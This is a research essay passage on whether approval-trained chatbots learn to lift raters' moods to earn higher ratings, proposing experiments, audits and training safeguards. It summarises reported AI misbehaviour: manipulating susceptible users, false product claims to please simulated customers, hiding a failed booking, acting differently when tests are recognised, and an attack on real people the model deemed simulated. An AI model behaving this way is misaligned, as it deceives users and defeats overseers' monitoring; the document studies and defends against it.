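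The evidence that models treat easily swayed raters differently comes from simulations. Williams and colleagues show that a model can learn to do this even when only a small minority of users are susceptible, provided that something in the conversation identifies them. A model might similarly learn that people who write gloomily give better ratings after a joke, while cheerful people rate the answer the same with or without one. This is conceivable, since bad moods seem to affect judgments more than good ones do. But the analysis of PRISM found no sign that some people consistently reward positive wording more than others, and no training experiment has found a model exploiting such a difference in real raters.

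There is no direct evidence for the strongest claim, that a model plans its words to put a rater in a better mood and so win a better rating. Wang and colleagues' models wrote out plans for making a user feel better, but they were following instructions to do so. Some of the scratchpads in Williams and colleagues' experiment contained apparent plans to manipulate simulated users, who had no moods. The o3 results make the claim more credible because they show that training can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants. Such a model could in principle learn that its grader is a person who rates more generously when amused.

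## How to tell whether a model is working on raters' moods

You can't tell from a high rating whether an answer helped a reader, suited her taste or cheered her up. Experiments on people come closest to separating these explanations, because researchers can control who reads which answers. Records of past ratings are cheaper to study but usually contain nothing about how the raters felt. Tests of the model alone can show when its answers become cheerful, but not how that affects readers.

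### Judging something unrelated

The most direct experiment compares two saved versions (checkpoints) of one model, from just before and just after approval training. Both versions answer the same everyday questions, and researchers randomly assign each participant to read one version's answers. Participants rate the answers and say briefly how they feel. Then they judge something unrelated, such as a photograph of an office chair.

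If the later version gives the woman with the stained jumper better advice, she has a reason to rate the advice higher, but not to like the chair more. A taste for jokes isn't a reason to like the chair more either. If readers of the later version's answers give the chair higher scores on average, the most likely reason is incidental affect, meaning that the answers put them in a better mood, which then influenced how they rated the chair.

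The chair is deliberately dull because mood seems to matter most when people judge things that stir little feeling. A second chatbot answer would be closer to what raters really judge, but a charming first answer may make the second look worse by comparison, which could cancel out the effect of mood. Few people would compare a chair with advice about blotting. The chair also shouldn't seem to come from the chatbot, because people may want to repay a computer that has helped them.

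Kim and colleagues' experiment with the trip to Japan is a good model for the procedure. The students first put ten words in alphabetical order, which was meant to even out the moods they arrived with. They then wrote about an exciting or peaceful event, and afterward saw the advertisement for the trip in what looked like a separate study, with its own heading and a different font. On a five-point scale, the excited students scored 2.98 for excitement and the peaceful ones 2.24. This fairly modest difference was enough to change their ratings of the trip, so the disguise seems to have worked.

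Good advice can cheer people up too. A woman who has just learned how to save her favourite jumper may like the chair more because the useful answer put her in a good mood. To separate the effect of advice from that of tone, the researchers could rewrite the later version's answers in the earlier version's tone, and the earlier version's answers in the later version's tone, then give each set to a new group. If the chair's score depends on the tone of the answers and not on their content, better advice can't be the explanation.

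The two versions should also differ only in approval training. Companies usually change several things between checkpoints, as OpenAI did in its GPT-4o update, so it would be better to train two copies from the same starting point, one with the reward for approval and one without.

### A warning and a delay

Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is to have some participants read, just before they judge the chair, a sentence saying that the cheerful tone of the answers may have affected how they feel. If they had been mistaking that feeling for a reaction to the chair, the chair should lose its advantage. Kim and colleagues combined their warning with a request to be impartial, so a cleaner test would ask everyone to be impartial and mention the tone to only half.

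The warning is less useful when the woman rates the answer itself, because she may decide that a funny answer deserves credit for being funny. A delay works better there. Some participants rate the answers immediately and others after 15 minutes of dull puzzles. Moods from short texts mostly fade within minutes, while an opinion about whether the advice was sound should last. If mood accounts for part of the later version's advantage, that advantage should shrink after the delay.

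The advantage of cheerful answers might also shrink after a delay because people forget what they read, and letting them reread the answers would expose them to the joke again. The researchers could check for forgetting by including pairs of answers with the same tone but different accuracy. If the delay reduces the advantage of cheerful answers more than that of accurate ones, general forgetting is a poor explanation, though people may still forget jokes faster than facts.

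These are the results to expect if only one explanation is true:

| What the researchers compare between versions | Later answers are better | Raters like the tone | The tone shifts mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the answer, straight away | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Rating of the answer in the earlier version's tone | Still higher | Advantage gone | Advantage gone |
| Rating of the answer after a delay | Still higher | Mostly still higher | Advantage much smaller |
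| Score for the chair | Same, unless being helped cheers people up | Same | Higher |
| Score for the chair after the warning | Same | Same | Advantage gone |

The chair can distinguish mood from taste without relying on anyone's account of their own feelings. The first two rows are the easiest to fill in, but they can't make that distinction.

A real model's higher ratings will probably have a mixture of causes. Suppose the later version's answers are rated 0.30 standard deviations higher at first and 0.25 higher after the delay, and the chair's ratings rise by 0.05 unless people read the warning. Mood would then account for roughly a sixth of the initial advantage, and better advice or a likeable tone would account for the rest.

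Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 6,400 people per group. Testing the warning would take about 51,000 altogether, because it compares two differences, each with its own margin of error, and so needs four groups with twice as many people in each. Long conversations about painful subjects are a more practical place to start. If mood raises ratings there by 0.17, the highest of the earlier estimates, the same test would need about 4,400 people in total. Asking each person to judge several dull objects would reduce the number further, because much of the variation in scores for one chair comes from people's taste in chairs.

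### Why measuring mood isn't enough

Asking people how they feel can change the result, because the question may lead them to notice where their mood came from and discount it, much as the question about the weather did in Schwarz and Clore's telephone study. Kim and colleagues' students rated their feelings before they saw the advertisement, and those feelings still affected their ratings of the trip, though the questionnaire didn't ask why they felt that way. A cautious researcher would ask a random half of the participants about their mood before they see the chair and the other half afterwards. If the chair's advantage is smaller among those asked beforehand, the question has probably removed some of the effect.

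Even a perfect measure of mood would leave the problem of what caused what. The usual approach is mediation analysis, which in its simplest form fits two equations:

mood = a × version

rating = c × version + b × mood

Version is 1 for the later model and 0 for the earlier one. The effect that passes through mood is a × b, and c is the remaining effect.

Suppose the later version raises mood by 0.2 standard deviations and ratings by 0.12. Among people who read the same version, ratings are 0.5 higher for each standard deviation of better mood. The analysis therefore attributes 0.10 (0.2 × 0.5) of the 0.12 increase to mood, which looks like strong evidence of mood-shifting.

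But the 0.5 may overstate the effect of mood. Some readers happened to need exactly the advice they got, so they were happier and also gave higher ratings. If mood itself raises ratings by only 0.2 per standard deviation, and useful advice accounts for the other 0.3, the effect through mood is 0.04, a third of the total. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because it makes the two groups of readers comparable but doesn't randomly assign moods within each group. The estimate can also be too low, because a single hurried question measures mood badly.

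In Kim and colleagues' second experiment, people whose feelings matched the advertisement had higher expectations that the trip would be as promised, and these expectations statistically accounted for the whole effect on ratings. This mediation result fits the theory, but it doesn't establish that the expectations came first. People who already liked the sound of the trip might have expected more of it as a result.

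Researchers can avoid the problem by changing mood separately, for example by showing people either a funny or a neutral film clip before they all rate the same answer. If the funny clip improved mood by 0.5 and ratings by 0.1, b would be about 0.2, whatever people thought of the advice. Multiplying b by the effect of the model's answers on mood gives a more trustworthy estimate, provided that amusement from a clip affects ratings the same way as amusement from a joke in the answer.

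Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a similar experiment for strain, comparing ratings made under neutral conditions with those made under induced stress. It would need ethical review because it could retraumatise some raters. The comedy-clip version would be much easier to approve, and it is the missing experiment on annotators' moods.

### Looking for mood in existing ratings

Developers already hold millions of ratings, so an audit could begin without recruiting anyone. The regression that Chatbot Arena used to estimate the effect of tone can't separate a taste for cheerfulness from a better mood. But an auditor with single ratings in the order that raters gave them could add the tone of the previous answer:

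rating = rater's usual score + γ × tone of this answer + φ × tone of the previous answer + length and other features

The weight γ combines taste, mood and any tendency for cheerful answers to be better. The weight φ is more informative. If a queue presents unrelated tasks in random order, a cheerful answer about stains should raise the score of the next answer, about tax, only through its effect on the rater. A positive φ would amount to a positive result on the chair test, using ordinary working data. A negative φ would suggest contrast, and a φ near zero could mean that the mood effect and contrast cancel out.

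This doesn't work well on users' own conversations, where one question leads to the next and the same model answers both. Side-by-side comparisons are also unsuitable, since a good mood may help both answers equally.

Auditors can also have a model rewrite answers to change the tone but not the content, and collect new ratings. The model should rewrite every answer twice, once plainly and once cheerfully, so that any quirks it introduces appear in both versions. Experts who don't know the purpose of the test could check that the facts, advice and length still match. Scoring both versions with the developer's reward model takes very little compute and shows whether training would reward the tone.

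A high score for the cheerful version wouldn't show why raters liked cheerfulness. To help find out whether mood is the reason, a separate group of readers could report their mood after each rewrite. If it is, the rewrites that cheer this group up most should gain the most in ratings from other people who weren't asked about their mood. Rewrites that add exclamation marks without improving anyone's mood should gain less. This evidence would only be suggestive, because the jokes that cheer people up are also the ones they think are good.

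### Drift, and five predictions about strained raters

A rater's judgments may change over a working day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for this drift within sessions, using timestamps to estimate how long someone has been working and when they took breaks. Their explanation becomes more credible if preferences drift with exposure to distressing material after allowing for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, and less credible if preferences stay stable or those other factors account for the drift.

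They also distinguish two ways that strain could affect the ratings. An annotator might bring it from an earlier job labelling violent material, in which case the effect should depend on her past assignments. Or the comparisons themselves might involve abuse or self-harm, in which case her preferences should shift as the share of such prompts rises during a session.

If a model's answers are shifting an annotator's mood, her ratings should depend on the tone of the answers she has just read. Ratings that change only with how long she has worked or how grim the prompts were would not show this. A tired annotator, for example, may prefer short answers whatever their tone. An audit for mood-shifting should therefore include both time on the task and the tone of recent answers.

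Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, which differ in how much an outsider can test:

| Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| The longer raters' exposure to distressing material, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Private records of individual raters |
| Trained models show the pattern most on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions | Only the models' answers |
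| Models trained with different raters in different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Answers, plus facts about raters and conditions that companies rarely publish |
| Affected models give people in distress more validation, relative to advice or resources, than models trained in standard conditions | The same |
| On borderline safety prompts, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often and refuse less | The same |

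The alternative they test is general training for a friendly manner, which they assume would make answers warmer by about the same amount on every subject. Mood-shifting could resemble either explanation. It could add a joke to an answer about laundry, which would look like general friendliness. It could also be strongest with unhappy users, since bad moods seem to affect judgments more than good ones do, and that would look like strain. So even a clear result on the second prediction wouldn't show whether answers had shifted anyone's mood.

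Their measurements could still be useful. One classifies each sentence of a reply as validating the user, asking a question or redirecting them towards a solution, and then calculates

(validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

A reply with four sentences of sympathy and one of advice scores 2.5. The planned audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. The audit compares replies with and without the developer's standing instructions, in case the instructions hide or produce the effect.

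A pilot study would apply the measurements to three checkpoints of Tülu 3, taken before preference training, after it, and after further training on answers that a program can check. The pilot would succeed only if, among other conditions, the contrast between distressing and neutral prompts differed between checkpoints by a d of more than 0.3. GPT-4o judged Tülu 3's new comparisons, so no human rater's mood could have affected those judgments directly. If a model trained on people's ratings became much more cheerful than Tülu 3 did, that would be a reason to look more closely at the raters, although the training data would probably differ in other ways too.

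### Does the tone depend on who is rating?

Tests of the model itself address the stronger claims, that it treats easily swayed raters differently or plans to improve their moods. The simplest test keeps the question the same and changes what the conversation implies about the rating. The conversation might imply that the app is about to ask for a thumbs-up, that a program will compare the answer with an answer key, or that the answer won't be rated. If the app asks for a rating after the fifth reply, testers can check whether that reply is unusually cheerful, and whether the extra cheerfulness moves to the second reply when the app asks then instead.

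Testing whether the model exploits a low mood is harder, because a user who mentions a miserable week deserves some kindness. Testers can allow for this by varying both the user's mood and whether the rating will be used. Imagine that a model adds something cheering to its replies at these rates:

| | Rating will be used | Rating won't be used |
|---|---|---|
| User seems fine | 20% | 18% |
| User seems low | 45% | 30% |

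The model cheers up users in a low mood 12 percentage points more often than other users when the rating won't be used, and 25 points more often when it will. The 12-point gap may be ordinary kindness, but the extra 13 points are suspicious, because an unhappy person doesn't need more kindness when her rating will be used. Testers could repeat the comparison with hints that the user depends on the chatbot or carefully checks what it writes, instead of a low mood, to see whether the model singles out people who are easily swayed.

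The same test should include a checkpoint from before approval training. A model may already turn cheerful whenever a conversation mentions ratings, because it has read thousands of friendly requests for customer reviews. The results would suggest that the model learned this from the ratings only if the extra gap grew during approval training.

To test whether a model plans to influence raters' moods, researchers could adapt the method Højmark and colleagues used on o3. One copy of the model would learn from invented documents that raters are more generous when amused, and another would learn that raters' moods don't affect their ratings. If the first copy joked more, and the difference was larger in later checkpoints, that would be the best evidence yet for the strongest claim. It would be evidence about the model's aims, but it wouldn't show whether the jokes worked.

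### Counting manipulation, and measuring its effect

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows why researchers need to measure people's reactions as well as the model's words. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In nine experiments, participants rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100, before and after learning more about it. They could then act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

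Two thirds of the participants chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Gemini always had the hidden goal of pushing them towards one side. For half of them, its instructions also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. For the other half, the instructions didn't mention these techniques and told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining third, the control group, read cards with arguments that favoured one side.

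Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and how often people changed their opinions or took action. For the first measure, an AI judge looked for eight techniques in the conversations about policy: appeals to guilt or fear, maligning other people, making users doubt their surroundings or their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. The judge found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it wasn't.

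More manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence. On policy, both kinds of chat changed people's opinions more than the cards did, but the chats with over three times as many manipulative replies weren't detectably more effective. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it had maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Even so, they make it risky to judge a model's influence by counting its manipulative techniques.

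The study measured people's opinions, actions and impressions of the model, not their moods. None of its eight techniques is a pleasant tone, and several would probably make people feel worse. But its two measures could easily be adapted to mood-shifting. A team could count jokes, compliments and reassurances in a model's answers, and separately measure how they affect readers' moods and the score for the chair. If the count rose during training but the effect on readers didn't, only the model's writing would have become more cheerful.

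Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so results from American volunteers may not apply to annotators elsewhere. The model also used manipulative techniques more often in computer-generated dialogues than with real people. The researchers think simulated participants probably behave differently from real ones, which is another reason to be careful with simulated raters.

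### When the model recognises the test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

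Models often recognise a test, but this doesn't always change what they do. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models acted in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring improved its results substantially, and misleading it about the test's purpose made them worse. All six models did worse in tests than in real use, so recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model look safer than it is.

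A small experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, fits this pattern. When an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of attempts instead of 34. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed (57 to 53 per cent). The post calls the result, which comes from a single task, very tentative. It still suggests that a test of tone shouldn't reveal what it is testing, as a prompt might if it dwells on the user's gloom and then mentions a rating twice.

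Anthropic has checked its models' internals, as well as their words, for signs that they recognise a test. Its readings of those internals linked test awareness to a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a test finds that a model is no more cheerful towards gloomy raters than towards others, nobody can yet calculate how much to discount that result for test awareness.

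A model may also wrongly conclude that the people it is dealing with are simulated. In July 2026, during an AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. By the same reasoning, a model that cheers up simulated raters to get better ratings shouldn't be excused because it knew they weren't real. A model that doesn't try this with simulated raters may still try it with real ones.

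If a model's written reasoning includes a plan to improve a rater's mood, the plan is worth investigating, but the absence of one proves little. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models which give invalid justifications for their actions could be harder to monitor. A model may also leave out its real reason. If developers punished a model for writing that a joke might win a better rating, it might stop writing this but keep joking.

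These problems mostly affect tests for the two stronger claims. If a model has become more cheerful with all raters alike, there is no reason to expect it to behave differently in a test. With users' permission, researchers could run the experiment with the chair by showing new readers answers that each version gave in ordinary use. The model would have written those answers before the experiment began, so it could not have adjusted them for the test.

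## Ways of collecting and using ratings that resist mood-shifting

A developer can make mood-shifting less effective at winning approval without first measuring how much of it occurs. But nobody appears to have tested precautions against mood-shifting itself, so the evidence comes from psychology experiments and attempts to prevent related problems, such as sycophancy and deception.

### Comparisons and narrower questions

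Side-by-side comparison makes it harder for an answer to be rewarded for the good mood it causes, because the mood can improve the rater's opinion of both answers. It works best if the rater reads both before judging either, so a developer could hide the rating buttons until she has scrolled to the end of each. Reading a second answer takes more time, which a paid annotator won't mind but a user who only wanted a quick answer might.

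A comparison can still fail if the rater gives an answer credit for making a joke. Comparing answers also does little to prevent ones that please people by misleading them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on a simulated customer's choices between two conversations, and the assistants still learned to make false claims that the customer liked.

Specific questions help keep mood out of the rating. Before giving an overall score, an annotator could say whether the advice would remove the stain, whether any step might damage wool and whether the answer leaves anything out. The earlier evidence supports this, since mood had less influence when people judged particular parts of their lives, or whether something would be useful rather than whether it would be fun. Answering these questions first also gives the annotator something besides her feelings to base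 the overall score on.

A rater's mood can still affect the overall score. A developer could avoid that by calculating the overall score from the scores for specific qualities, but then qualities not on the list wouldn't count, and a model might learn to satisfy the list while getting worse in other ways. A friendly tone could also raise the accuracy score through the halo effect. Having one person judge the facts and another judge the tone would reduce this, but would nearly double the cost. None of these methods suits ordinary users, who will rarely fill in a form to rate an answer.

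### Reminders and delays

Reminding evaluators that their feelings may come from something other than what they are rating is the easiest way to weaken mood's effect on a rating. This worked well in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but it may be less effective when the answer itself caused the feeling.

An annotator who sees the same warning about mood two hundred times a day will probably stop reading it, so a developer could show it on a random tenth of tasks instead. If cheerful answers get lower ratings on those tasks than on the rest, the warning is having an effect, and the difference is a rough estimate of how much annotators' feelings had been raising those ratings.

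Waiting before collecting the rating should also help, because moods from short texts mostly fade within minutes. Requiring annotators to check an answer's claims before scoring it adds some delay. For users, the app could ask the next day whether the stain came out. By then the joke will have little effect on the user's rating, and she will know whether the advice worked.

Asking users for ratings the next day yields fewer of them. If 5 per cent of users would rate an answer immediately and 1 per cent would reply the next day, the developer needs five times as many conversations to collect the same number of ratings. The people who reply may also be unrepresentative, for example because the advice turned out badly for them.

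### Outside raters and plain rewrites

A model has less chance to shift the mood of a rater who wasn't part of the conversation. If she reads only a short summary and the last reply, the earlier jokes can't affect her mood. Williams and colleagues point out that a model also usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. With a user, it can adapt to the many things she reveals about herself as she types. This protection disappears when annotators chat with the model themselves and rate its replies as they go, which some developers have asked them to do.

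However, outsiders don't know whether the advice worked or whether the user found the sympathy comforting or cloying, and someone has to let them read a private conversation. Flattery of other people can also sway them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy raised ratings more among people imagining themselves in a stranger's dispute than among people discussing their own.

A stronger measure is to remove the tone before anyone rates the answer. A model rewrites every answer in the same plain style, raters judge the rewrites, and the developer applies their ratings to the original answers. Raters never see the jokes in the originals, so those jokes can't change their mood. The reward model would still learn to favour jokes if they tended to appear in better answers, but not because they amused raters.

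Rewriting each answer requires an extra model call, and the rewriting model may introduce mistakes or correct existing ones without notice. Rewriting can also remove something the user needed, such as a gentle way of giving bad news. It also doesn't remove moods caused by the content, such as relief at good news about a lump.

### Asking for the rating somewhere else

People tend to be polite when someone asks what they think of that person's work. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) tested whether they are also polite to computers, in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants rated a computer more favourably when they answered questions about it on that computer than when they answered on an identical one or on paper. Answers given on the same computer also varied less, as one would expect if some participants were hiding criticisms.

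*The Media Equation*, by Reeves and Nass, describes an experiment in which a computer displayed 20 facts about American life, tested participants on them and then displayed praise for its own teaching. In the first version, half of the 22 participants rated the teaching on that computer and half on another across the room. Those who used the same computer were more positive on 20 of 22 adjectives, including "accurate" and "helpful". A later version with recorded voices had much the same result. When the researchers explained the idea afterwards, every participant denied that they would ever change a rating to be polite to a computer.

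A later replication did not find the effect. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors"), Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same computer and a different one. In the original study, which had ten people in each group, the averages were 5.6 and 4.5. With 132 people, the new result has a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation in either direction, which rules out the original effect but not one as small as mood might have.

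FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists a 2020 experiment with robots as another failed replication. Results with smartphones were mixed. When Carolus and colleagues had 108 people evaluate a phone, their ratings were no different whether they answered on that phone or on another unfamiliar one, but were harsher when they answered on their own.

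Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine socially while it is new to them, and that desktop computers stopped being new long ago. Participants may also have assumed that both machines were connected and been polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people will still treat chatbots socially, because chatbots are newer and give many more social cues than a desktop computer. This is a plausible expectation rather than a finding.

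Users may rate a chatbot more generously out of politeness, even when their mood hasn't improved. Moving the question to a separate page should reduce politeness and the urge to repay a favour, but it would reduce the effect of mood only by adding a short delay, and each extra click would lose some ratings. A simpler version is for the app to ask for the rating in neutral words, instead of having the chatbot end its message with "How did I do?"

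### Correcting for tone and limiting the thumbs

Developers can also leave the ratings as they are and change how training uses them. One way is to subtract the part of the reward that comes from tone:

corrected score = reward model's score − γ × tone

Here tone is 1 for a cheerful answer and 0 for a plain one. The developer estimates γ by measuring how much higher the reward model scores cheerful rewrites of answers than plain ones. After the correction, a cheerful tone no longer raises the score on average. The method needs no new ratings and resembles Chatbot Arena's adjustment to its rankings. Estimating γ from ordinary votes would be riskier, because cheerful answers may be better in other ways, and the correction would then penalise quality.

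Because γ is an average, it can be wrong in particular cases. Cheerfulness may raise ratings a lot for answers about recipes and lower them for answers about tax, so a single γ would correct the recipe ratings too little and make the tax ratings less accurate. The correction also covers only what the developer measures. If exclamation marks no longer raise the corrected rating, a model may learn to offer unwarranted reassurance, which can improve a reader's mood without sounding cheerful.

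A simpler precaution is to give little weight to thumbs-up data, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward in the GPT-4o update. But users are sometimes right about which responses are better, so a developer who discounts their ratings may miss real improvements.

Giving approval a small weight doesn't guarantee protection, however, so developers have to consider that weight together with the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the earlier worked example, even if approval made up only a quarter of the reward, a very weak penalty (λ = 0.01) would let training multiply the odds of a joke by about 16 if it ran until it reached the best balance between reward and penalty.

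Thumbs-down ratings may deserve separate treatment. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so developers could have people read those conversations to find the fault, without turning each click into a reward. Bad moods may affect ratings more than good moods do, and a person reading the conversation might notice that the user was just having an awful day.

### Feedback after the outcome

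A user who rates advice straight away is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the answer she has just read influences her prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that this gives a model a reason to make people too optimistic. They distinguish two ways of valuing an answer:

- foresight value: the benefit the user expects, given what she believes after the conversation
- hindsight value: the benefit expected from a separate simulation of what happens next

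The simulation determines what is true of the product without using the conversation, so the model can't make it less accurate by writing a more hopeful answer. Training on hindsight should therefore remove the incentive to mislead, even if the simulated outcomes are imperfect.

Liang and colleagues tested the timing of feedback in a simulated shop. A language model played a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about the products because only the chatbot could see the specifications. The customer compared pairs of conversations either right after deciding what to buy or after learning whether the purchase met its requirements. As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the customer fell. In one example, the trained chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

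The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from one of two trained chatbots. People rated the service from 1 to 5, once before and once after learning whether the product was what they needed. Real benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
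|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they found out what they had bought, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

The experiment was about false beliefs and did not measure mood. Still, collecting feedback after the outcome should weaken mood's effect on ratings, because the mood from the conversation has had time to fade and the rater has better evidence. She may be in a good mood because the stain came out, but then the answer deserves credit for that.

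Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and simulating them takes extra computing. Many conversations also have no clear outcome, including most about grief or loneliness, where mood may matter most. Liang and colleagues add that a simple simulation may not capture events that unfold over many stages. People who bought nothing also received no further information before giving their second rating, so a chatbot that talked customers out of a good purchase might never get a lower rating for it.

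### Rating an answer that the user didn't get

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a similar problem, in which a hypothetical personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and may learn to make her easier to satisfy. The paper proposes separating the action the system takes from the action the user rates. The system draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the user to rate the other. Training uses only that rating.

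Suppose the action that the system carries out (a) changes the rater's state and so adds an amount c to whatever rating she gives next. The rating of the other action (k) is then

rating = true approval of k + c

A common training method, called policy gradient, multiplies this rating by the direction in which the policy would have to change to make k more likely. On average, the update is

average of (true approval of k × direction for k) + (average c × average direction)

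The second part is zero. Probabilities always add up to one, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and the directions cancel out on average. The calculation can separate c from the direction only because the system drew the two actions independently.

Suppose a chatbot jokes in 10 per cent of its replies, and a joke adds 0.05 to the user's next rating. If users rate the replies they receive, joking replies gain 0.05 and plain ones gain nothing. If they rate a separately drawn reply instead, one user in ten has just read a joke in the reply she received, so joking and plain replies both gain 0.005 on average and joking has no advantage.

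Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents could interfere with their own feedback. Ordinary algorithms learned to interfere, while the decoupled algorithms avoided it and still did their tasks well. The method works even if the person giving approval doesn't recognise the interference, so it would be useful against moods that raters don't notice.

In the simulated world, a supervisor can judge a proposed action before anyone carries it out, but a person rating a chatbot's joke has to read it first, and by then it has cheered her up. Decoupling would stop earlier replies from raising their own ratings by improving the rater's mood, but the rated reply would still benefit from the mood it creates. Having people rate a plain summary of that reply might prevent this, but it would hide how well the reply is written.

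The proof also assumes that c is the same for every action the person might rate. A good mood probably raises ratings of dull answers more than ratings of excellent or terrible ones, so the effect wouldn't fully cancel. Users also have to judge an answer they didn't need, and the method collects no feedback on the one they used. Few customers would put up with that, though paid annotators might.

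### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two familiar remedies on the models that had learned to please susceptible simulated users. First, they mixed examples from two public collections of safety ratings into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the models did better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the extra data made them look safer than they were.

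One likely reason is that the safety examples and the users' feedback covered different situations. A model can learn to refuse a stranger's request for something dangerous and still learn to encourage a dependent user's gambling. If that is the reason, adding thousands of serious answers about tax may not stop a model from learning to joke with people who ask about laundry.

The second remedy was a filter in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed those it judged harmful before they could serve as examples of good behaviour. The researchers tried four versions: a general instruction to spot harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best, and combining versions didn't add their benefits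 together.

The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. When users wanted support for harmful plans or extreme opinions, it caught most of the bad conversations. The few it missed were borderline, but training on them was enough to make the model consistently harmful. In the travel-booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying that a booking had succeeded, so the model learned to talk users out of the trip, perhaps by mentioning the weather. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though its input showed that the booking tool had failed and its instructions warned specifically against hiding such errors.

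A filter for mood-shifting would probably have the same weakness. It could remove answers stuffed with jokes and compliments, but training would still reward charm mild enough to pass. GPT-4o-mini is a weak judge by today's standards. A better judge should catch more, but it would also need a cutoff.

### Checks before release

A developer can still decline to release a model that training has made too eager to please. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update before releasing it, but the tests didn't lead it to hold the update back. The following week, it announced several changes. It said it would treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes offer volunteers an early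 version. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI already had research on mirroring and emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made it part of the release process. None of the announced changes involves measuring users' moods. A test for sycophancy would probably catch a model that praises bad plans but miss one that gives mediocre advice charmingly. Pre-release tests also leave the training incentive in place, so the developer may have to fix the same problem again in the next model.

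When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. Users complained that the new model was cold. Within about a week, OpenAI made it friendlier by adding phrases such as "Good question", and said that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. This suggests that a company can measure sycophancy separately from warmth, but also that users will keep pushing for more warmth.

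### Replacing people with models

Using models as raters would stop responses from winning approval by shifting the rater's mood, because a joke can't put a model in a better mood. But models may have inherited a bias from human raters, and emotional words can change what a model writes, whether or not it feels anything.

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, August 2026) measured this effect on advice from six commercial models. The models talked to invented users who had decided to do something rash, such as leaving a job to write full-time with about 500 followers and $75 a month from writing. Some users gave all the facts in one message. Others spread the same facts over several messages, either neutrally or with expressions of burnout, loneliness and desperation. All then asked the model to confirm that they had made a good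 choice.

Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they endorsed the plan. The average was 12.2 when the facts came in one message, 18.6 when they came in several neutral ones and 31.5 when the user also expressed distress. The first difference could be due to chance, so emotion seems to have mattered more than the length of the conversation. The models varied widely:

| Model | Neutral user | Distressed user |
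|---|---|---|
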